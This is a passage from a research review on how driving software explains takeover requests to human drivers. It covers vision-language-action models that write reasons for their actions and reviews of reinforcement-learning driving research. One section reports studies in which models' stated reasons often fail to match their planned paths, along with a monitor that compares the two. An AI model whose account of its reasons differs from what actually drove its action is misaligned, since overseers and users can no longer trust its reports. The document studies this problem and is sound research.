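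In one case, the trained agent steered left and braked at a junction where the altered agent drove straight on and went off the road. The explanation was a single event in training episode 435, when the agent had driven straight on in the same situation and gone off the road. Without that event, the trained agent would have driven straight on too.

A developer can look up episode 435 and decide whether the agent learned the right lesson from it, but a driver with ten seconds to take over can't use this information because it concerns a past mistake, not the road ahead. The method is also exact only for an agent that uses a table, and a large neural network would need approximate methods. Many of the agent's choices were near ties, which may be one reason a single experience could change them.

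### Explaining the car before the drive

Some handovers begin with the driver, who has to judge when the car needs her help. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) studied how to prepare a person for this. In their formal model, the person can interrupt the agent at any step and take over for a fixed time, but each interruption carries a penalty. She does best if she interrupts only when the agent is about to act worse than she would.

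Menkes and colleagues doubt that people can take in an explanation and decide whether to interrupt within moments. They propose showing them a few clips of the agent's past driving beforehand. To choose the clips, their software trains a simple model to imitate the agent using a candidate set of clips, then measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in situations the clips don't show. If it predicts them well, the clips are probably informative for people too.

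In one study, 160 people watched clips of a simulated car that drove well in three motorway lanes but badly in the leftmost one. Each person watched five clips, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would rather take control. People who had watched a high-scoring set of clips recognised the problem with the left lane more often than people who had watched a low-scoring set (*p* = 0.02).

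Participants didn't drive, and they could infer from the choice between two scenes that one of them might need intervention, a hint real drivers don't get. The study also had no group without clips, so it compares good summaries with poor ones and doesn't measure the benefit of having a summary at all. Still, the approach could help with silent failures. Drivers in Matsuo and colleagues' study crashed less after hearing about the car's limits, which is some evidence that this kind of preparation carries over to driving.

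### Driving models that put reasons into words

Since 2025, the most direct approach has been to train the driving model to write out a reason. These vision-language-action models take camera images and produce both text and a path for the car. A prominent one, which NVIDIA describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), writes a short explanation and then plans the next six seconds of driving, all in about a tenth of a second. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, has produced sentences such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."

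NVIDIA first had to create examples of good reasons for driving decisions. For each of 700,000 video segments, a person or an AI model identified what could influence the car's next decision, using only the two seconds of video before that decision. The person or model then picked at most one speed decision and at most one steering decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking the decision to its causes. The two-second limit keeps the explanation from citing information that was not yet available to the car.

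The model first learned to imitate these examples. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- **Quality of the reason.** Another AI model compares the reason with the reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency.** The software converts the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The reward is 1 if these match the behaviour described in the text, and 0 otherwise.
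- **Quality of the path.** The path should be close to what a human driver did, avoid collisions and be smooth.

The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If four outputs have total rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 3, so training makes the first more likely and the last two less likely.

In difficult scenes, the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often. Reinforcement learning also improved the quality of its reasons by 45 per cent and their consistency with the path by 37 per cent, although the training rewarded these same qualities.

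If the text is "change lane to the left" but the path stays in the lane, training with the consistency reward can remove the mismatch by changing the path to fit the text, or by changing the text to fit a path that the model would have chosen anyway. The reward is the same in both cases, but the reason influences the driving only in the first.

### Testing whether the stated reason matters

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. They used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

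One explanation is that the path doesn't have to depend on the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce both from the same visual features, partly because writing out long reasons is too slow for real-time driving. Alpamayo does use the text to plan the path, but it also uses the camera images. It could therefore detect the cones, plan a lane change directly from the images, and write a sentence about the cones that had no effect on the path.

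Researchers can test this by changing the text and leaving everything else alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did so with four models. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and calculated

effect of meaning = (shift in path after a change of meaning) − (shift in path after a paraphrase).

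For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision in the text moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so rewriting the decision had about 19 per cent of that effect. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler than when they changed its meaning, so the presence of text seems to affect these models more than what it says.

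The 19 per cent figure is hard to interpret, though. The edited reason contradicted the camera images, and a safe car should give little weight to a sentence about a blocked road when the road is visibly clear. The small effect could mean that the reasons have little influence on the driving in general, or that the model gives them little weight when they conflict with the images.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a much larger effect with Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model on an empty road in a simulator and kept replacing its written reason with one about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. The simulated images differed from the real video the model had trained on, which probably made the model rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper bound.

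ORION's text agreed with its driving better than Alpamayo's did, but this agreement was misleading evidence that its reasons were faithful. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted one of ORION's own reasons for braking, the model planned to travel a shorter distance. Shuffling the words into nonsense had the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no such effect in Alpamayo 1.5. Its path stayed the same when they swapped in reasons that called for conflicting behaviour, whichever of its inputs they masked. They tested only one scene, so this result counts for less than the other two experiments, but it suggests that the text's influence varies a lot between situations. They also asked 13 models thousands of questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would have gone ahead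 if the light had been red. How well a model answered had almost no correlation with how accurately it predicted the car's path (*r* = −0.1).

Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and check whether the car does what it describes. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the car's path ended to the left or right of its original heading, and compared that with the side given in the text. The two matched in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than chance, but in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA on one set of scenes. Some of the apparent contradictions may not be real, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

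Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, dealt with bends by measuring the path relative to the lanes. They first checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand and judged a third of them unreliable. Most of the unreliable reasons cited something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the path didn't match the text. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

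| Test of Alpamayo 1.5 | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: false reason on an empty road | Much slower driving | Unfamiliar simulated images |
| Manalu and colleagues: decision in the text rewritten | 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras | Text contradicts the images |
| Chembu and colleagues: reasons swapped | No change in the path | One scene |
| Manalu and colleagues: stated side against the path | 71 of 155 agree | Bends may distort the count |
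| Yu and colleagues: reliable reasons against the path | 74 of 100 agree | Agreement doesn't prove influence |

These results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons sometimes influence its driving, but that nobody can tell from a reason alone whether it did. Foutter and colleagues tried to make explanations more faithful by training a model with a critic that checks each link from the scene to the reason, the decision and the path. This model scored 4 per cent higher on their measure of faithfulness than one rewarded only for consistency. They point out that a perfect score is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, because a model could produce a fully consistent explanation and still choose its path some other way.

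Faithfulness matters less to a driver during a handover than to an engineer. If the lane really is closed, "lane closed ahead" helps the driver even if the policy was reacting to something else. She needs the message to be true of the road, so the unreliable third of the reasons is a bigger problem for her than the mismatched paths. Reliability was especially poor for lane changes, the manoeuvre a closing lane requires, with only 16 of 42 reasons passing. Faithfulness becomes important to her over many trips, because unfaithful reasons mislead her about what the car can handle.

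A car could also use these mismatches to decide when to slow down or request a takeover. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares the reason with the path while the car is driving. It flagged most of the unsafe paths that contradicted their reasons, but it often raised false alarms, and it can't detect an unsafe path that matches its reason.

### What only drivers can show

The tests of these driving models measure how far a path moves or how often text and path agree. No driver takes part, so the tests don't measure takeover time or quality. A method could pass every test and still produce messages that a driver misses, misunderstands or hears too late.

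Suppose that a true message saves the driver 2 seconds of searching and a false one wastes 3, because she looks for something that isn't there. These figures are invented, and no computer test can supply the real ones. If a share *f* of the messages is false, the average saving is 2(1 − *f*) − 3*f* = 2 − 5*f* seconds. A third of the messages in Yu and colleagues' sample were false, which would give an average saving of only a third of a second. If more than 40 per cent were false, she would be better off with a plain chime. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so the share on ordinary roads could be quite different.

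These values would also change with experience, since drivers may learn to ignore messages that are often false, or to check the road before believing them. To find out, researchers would have to give drivers many handovers with messages from real software, including its mistakes, and compare the results with those from a plain takeover request for the same hazards. The second study that Tabrez and colleagues planned comes closest to this, though each driver would need enough handovers for some of the messages to be wrong.

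## What reviews of reinforcement learning research show about explainability

Hardly any methods for explaining learned driving policies have reached a driver who has to take over. One possible reason is that researchers who train driving software by reinforcement learning have concentrated on autonomy, meaning how well the car drives without help, and neglected explainability. Reviews that count papers are the natural place to check this, since the claim is about how much research addresses each topic.

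### Counts that start from explanation

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, searched four digital libraries for work on explaining reinforcement learning. They narrowed 520 papers to 25, most from 2019. Sixteen used video games as their example, five used simple grid worlds and four used robots. Only two focused on autonomous vehicles. Wells and Bednarz had expected more, because many of the papers gave such vehicles as a reason for the research.

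The reviews also found few user studies. In one, Pynadath and colleagues teamed people with a simulated military robot that advised them on what to do next. The robot might tell them, for example, how often its image processing missed armed people. Such explanations could improve the team's performance, and similar research on driving might test whether they also help a driver and an automated car.

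Two of the 25 papers on explanation concern driving, but the claim is about the share of driving research that concerns explanation. Two papers would be 20 per cent of the research on reinforcement learning for driving if researchers had published only 10 such papers in those years, and 0.2 per cent if they had published 1,000. Wells and Bednarz did not count the driving papers because they were asking a different question.

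A newer review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. It found 84 relevant publications, but its search terms required every paper to mention explanation or interpretation, so it can't show how many driving papers ignore the subject. It also covers much more than reinforcement learning, including software that recognises traffic signs.

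The review offers some indirect support for the claim. Explanation researchers gave less attention to control (carrying out the planned steering and braking) than to any other task of driving software, even though others were working intensively on safe control by reinforcement learning. According to the review's summary tables, developers had run user studies for only seven of about 80 methods.

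### A count that starts from driving

*Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing figure. It reviews about 80 studies that used deep reinforcement learning on motorways, slip roads, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights, and records which of five criteria each study addressed.

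| Criterion | Studies | Share | A typical way to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving efficiency | 63 | 78% | A reward for speed |
| Driving safety | 47 | 58% | A penalty for collisions |
| Training efficiency | 44 | 54% | A network that learns faster |
| Interpretability | 32 | 40% | A car-following formula or fixed safety rules |
| Unselfishness | 29 | 36% | Training several cars for their joint benefit |

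Interpretability comes well behind speed, as the claim predicts. But 40 per cent does not clearly amount to neglect, and by the same count more than 40 per cent of the studies failed to address safety. Tian and colleagues counted a study as addressing safety only if it presented evidence, such as fewer collisions, so their count could leave out studies that aimed to improve safety.

The bigger problem is what they accepted as interpretability. One study qualified because it trained the car in light traffic before heavy traffic, much as people learn to drive. Eight others qualified by using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another vehicle:

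acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*₀/*g*)²].

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *g* the gap to the vehicle in front and *g*₀ the target gap. Suppose *a* = 2 m/s², *v* = 24 m/s, *v*₀ = 30 m/s, *g* = 45 m and *g*₀ = 36 m. The speed term is then 0.41 and the gap term 0.64, so the acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.41 − 0.64) = −0.1 m/s². Because the gap term is larger, an engineer can see that the car is slowing slightly mainly because of the vehicle in front.

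Software could turn this into the message "slowing for car ahead", but a study qualified just by using the formula. None of the features that Tian and colleagues list under interpretability is a message to a driver. So around 40 per cent of studies may have made some part of the software easier for engineers to follow, but the share that explained anything to a driver could be close to zero.

Nobody appears to have counted the second share directly, though it would take little work. If two readers checked 200 randomly chosen papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found explanations for drivers in 10 of them, the true share would probably lie between about 2 and 9 per cent. They would need to count these explanations separately from formulas and diagrams for engineers, or the result would be as hard to interpret as the 40 per cent figure.

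Growth in explanation research doesn't answer the question either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, a later systematic review, covers 189 studies from five years, compared with the 25 that Wells and Bednarz found. Part of the increase may come from different search methods. Driving research has also been growing fast, as Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) show in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If the number of explanation papers tripled while the number of driving papers quadrupled, the share would fall by a quarter.

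### Scores without a driver

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that used CARLA, a free driving simulator, and found 95 different metrics. The common ones include whether the car finished its route, how often it crashed, how fast it went and how well it kept to its lane. None of these common metrics concerns explanation, and Delavari and colleagues say the research seldom considers interpretability or passengers' trust.

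Kusuma, Kurniawan and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern in 26 studies that used one popular training algorithm. The two most common of the 14 metrics were collision rate, measured in 15 studies, and success rate, measured in eight. They call transparency the studies' weakest point, but by transparency they mean how fully researchers reported their work. Zhang and colleagues propose six criteria for a good benchmark, none of which mentions a human driver. The criteria include realism, variety and low computing requirements.

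Eleven of the papers in the CARLA review report a "driving score", which combines progress with penalties. In the original version of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, the score for a route was

score = *R* × *P*,

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed. *P* starts at 1, and each offence multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80 per cent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The final result is the average over all routes.

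Suppose the closed lane is 60 per cent of the way along a route.

| What the car does there | *R* | *P* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces its way into the next lane, hits a vehicle and finishes | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Stops safely and sounds a chime | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Stops safely and says "lane closed ahead, left lane occupied" | 60 | 1 | 60 |

All three cars get the same score. To raise it, a research team would have to get the car past the roadworks without a collision, because improving the message wouldn't change the score.

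The rewards used in training can even discourage a good handover. Tian and colleagues give this one from a motorway study:

reward = −*C* − 0.1(*v*ₘₐₓ − *v*) − 0.4(*L* − 1)².

*C* is the penalty for a collision, *v* is the car's speed, *v*ₘₐₓ is the maximum speed, and *L* equals 1 when the car is in its target lane. If the maximum is 30 metres a second, a car doing 25 in its target lane gets a reward of −0.5 at each step. If it slows to 15 to give its driver more time to look up, it gets −1.5. Training with this reward would make the policy less likely to slow down for the driver.

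These scores and rewards leave out the driver, but they may be as much a symptom of the neglect as a cause. Researchers interested in explanations could have added a measure of them. Video games also count against the benchmark theory, because they have very clear scores and still supplied most of the examples in Wells and Bednarz's review. Perhaps explanation researchers chose games because games are cheap and ready to use.

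### Other possible causes

The CARLA driving simulator provides roads, weather, traffic and sensors, but it doesn't simulate a driver who looks up from a tablet when the car signals a handover. Training with a real person would take a long time. Delavari and colleagues note that some policies need thousands of episodes of training before they drive acceptably. If each episode included a one-minute handover, 10,000 of them would take a person about 167 hours. A simulated driver would save this time, but researchers would need experiments with real drivers to find out how the simulated one should react to each message.

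This is a good reason not to train policies with drivers, but a weaker reason not to test finished policies with them, since many of the simulator experiments on takeover requests used only 20 to 60 participants. Researchers can also represent the driver more simply. In one paper from the CARLA review, the policy received measures of the driver's stress or excitement as an input.

Wells and Bednarz suggest two technical causes. The first is that a policy makes a long series of connected decisions, so an explanation may have to cover several at once, as in "I slowed down, waited and then changed lanes to avoid a collision". A whole trip is therefore hard to explain, but a handover is easier because the driver mostly needs to know about one problem on the road ahead.

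The second is that reinforcement learning usually doesn't use human-labelled data, so the software has no examples of good reasons to learn from. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Kuznietsov and colleagues list seven systems that go directly from camera images to driving decisions and also produce written reasons. Their developers evaluated them on datasets of driving scenes that people had annotated with explanations or similar information. Researchers seem to build systems that give explanations when they have examples to train them on. NVIDIA's 700,000 labelled video segments for Alpamayo suggest that the obstacle is mostly cost.

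Another possible cause is that many researchers are aiming for cars that never hand over control. Zhang and colleagues say the motive for large-scale autonomous driving is to replace human drivers with automated controllers. Research on takeover requests is of no use for a car without a driver, which could explain why the field has produced so few messages for drivers. It doesn't explain why explainability in general is neglected, because engineers still have to find faults in driverless cars and investigators still have to work out why they crash.

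Commercial secrecy is the least convincing cause. Wells and Bednarz point out that a company may not want its software to reveal too much about how it works, and that explanations cost money to develop. But secrecy inside companies can't explain what university researchers choose to study. A message such as "lane closed ahead" also reveals almost nothing about the software, so a carmaker could show it without helping competitors.

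None of these reviews tests the causes against one another. The lack of labelled reasons and the cost of involving drivers have the most support, and both are getting easier to overcome. A lack of interest would be harder to fix, but counting papers can't show whether researchers lack the interest or the means.

### Human takeovers as training data

In this research, people who take over from a car usually do so to teach it. *Human as AI Mentor*, a 2024 paper by Huang, Sheng and colleagues, describes a typical method. A person watches a simulated car learn to drive, takes control when the car gets into danger, and demonstrates what it should have done. The software learns from these demonstrations, so nobody has to design a reward by hand. It is also designed to keep takeovers rare, to spare the person effort.

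Suppose the simulated car is approaching the closed lane. The policy assigns a value of 5 to holding speed and 2 to braking, so the car holds its speed. The person takes over and brakes. Training then raises the value of braking in this situation to, say, 4 and lowers the value of holding speed to 3. The next time, the car brakes by itself. The numbers are invented, and a real method adjusts the weights of a neural network instead of two separate values, but the values change in the same direction.

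In this arrangement, information passes from the person to the car. The person has been watching all along, as a good driver does at Level 2, and takes over because of something she has seen, so she needs no takeover request or explanation. The resulting data are a poor guide to what a driver needs when she has been reading and the car starts the handover.

In the 2026 experiment by Irfan and colleagues, the teacher was a program that followed fixed rules. It demonstrated good driving and could intervene when the car should give way. The training log recorded whether each action came from the learner or the teacher, so a researcher could in principle trace a learner's habit back to an intervention.

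Irfan and colleagues also tested what they call a handover, although both parties were software. One policy drove towards a failure, and the fully trained agent took control at some point in the last 2 seconds. The agent reached the goal in three of these runs but failed in others, even though it didn't have to look up or find the pedals. No explanation could have helped it, so some handovers can be improved only by making them earlier.

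Training a car to hand over control less often improves safety if the car actually drives better, but it also gives drivers less practice. Drivers in simulators take over faster when they have already done it in the same experiment, so a driver whose car hands over twice a year may be slow each time. She is also unlikely to remember what the car can't do, so it is more useful to her to be told why the car is handing over.

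A car could learn which explanations work from the same kind of data. It would have to log the message it gave at each takeover, how hard the driver braked and how steadily she steered. Engineers could then train a policy for choosing messages, using the quality of her takeover as the reward. For safety, the car would have to choose among messages that engineers had already tested, since trying a bad one on a motorway could cause a crash.

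### How much the imbalance matters

Some neglect of explainability may be reasonable, because a car has to drive well before it needs to explain its actions to a driver. Delavari and colleagues report that policies trained in the CARLA simulator still drive worse than experienced people, and that few have been used outside it. According to one of the papers they review, such policies are unfit for real roads until their success rate approaches 100 per cent.

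Qing and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that driving requires both high performance and explanations suited to users, and that the lack of explainability is one of the main things holding deep reinforcement learning back. Explanations can also improve performance by exposing faults, such as the missing cyclist data in Kenny and colleagues' car. A benchmark that counted collisions would not have revealed that fault, because the car always stopped in time.

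The two aims don't have to conflict. Six of the studies that Tian and colleagues reviewed met all five of their criteria, although interpretability was the easiest to meet on paper. In a car with a driver, explainability also shouldn't wait until the driving is nearly perfect. A car that often reaches its limits hands over control more often, so its driver needs good takeover requests now.

A different reply is that a driver taking over needs to know about the road, and only engineers need to know how the network works. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a decision justifiable if someone can explain why it was good, whether or not they can explain how the software reached it. "Lane closed ahead" justifies a handover in this sense, so drivers may lose little when researchers neglect the explainability of the policy itself.

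This reply is right about most hazards a driver can see. But a policy might also request a takeover on an ordinary-looking road because the scene differs too much from its training data. The reason is then in the software. An engineer also has to understand the policy before the car can tell its driver which situations it handles badly.

The older counts may also be out of date. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the literature in September 2023 and found hardly any generative models, but noted that these models, which can produce text, might one day explain their own decisions. Driving models that write out their reasons have since become common enough to have their own reviews. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu (2026) describes a clear trend towards interpretable "glass-box" systems. Yu also describes an unresolved conflict, since reasoning in language is slow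 and a car has to react within milliseconds.

That conflict is less serious for a takeover request. If the software needs half a second to write its reason, the driver loses at most half a second of the time she has to take over, and the car can sound the chime while the software writes. The larger obstacle is still that the reasons are often wrong. Alpamayo's training rewards the quality of the stated reason, which the common CARLA metrics don't measure, but a reason that a driver could not use in time would score just as well.
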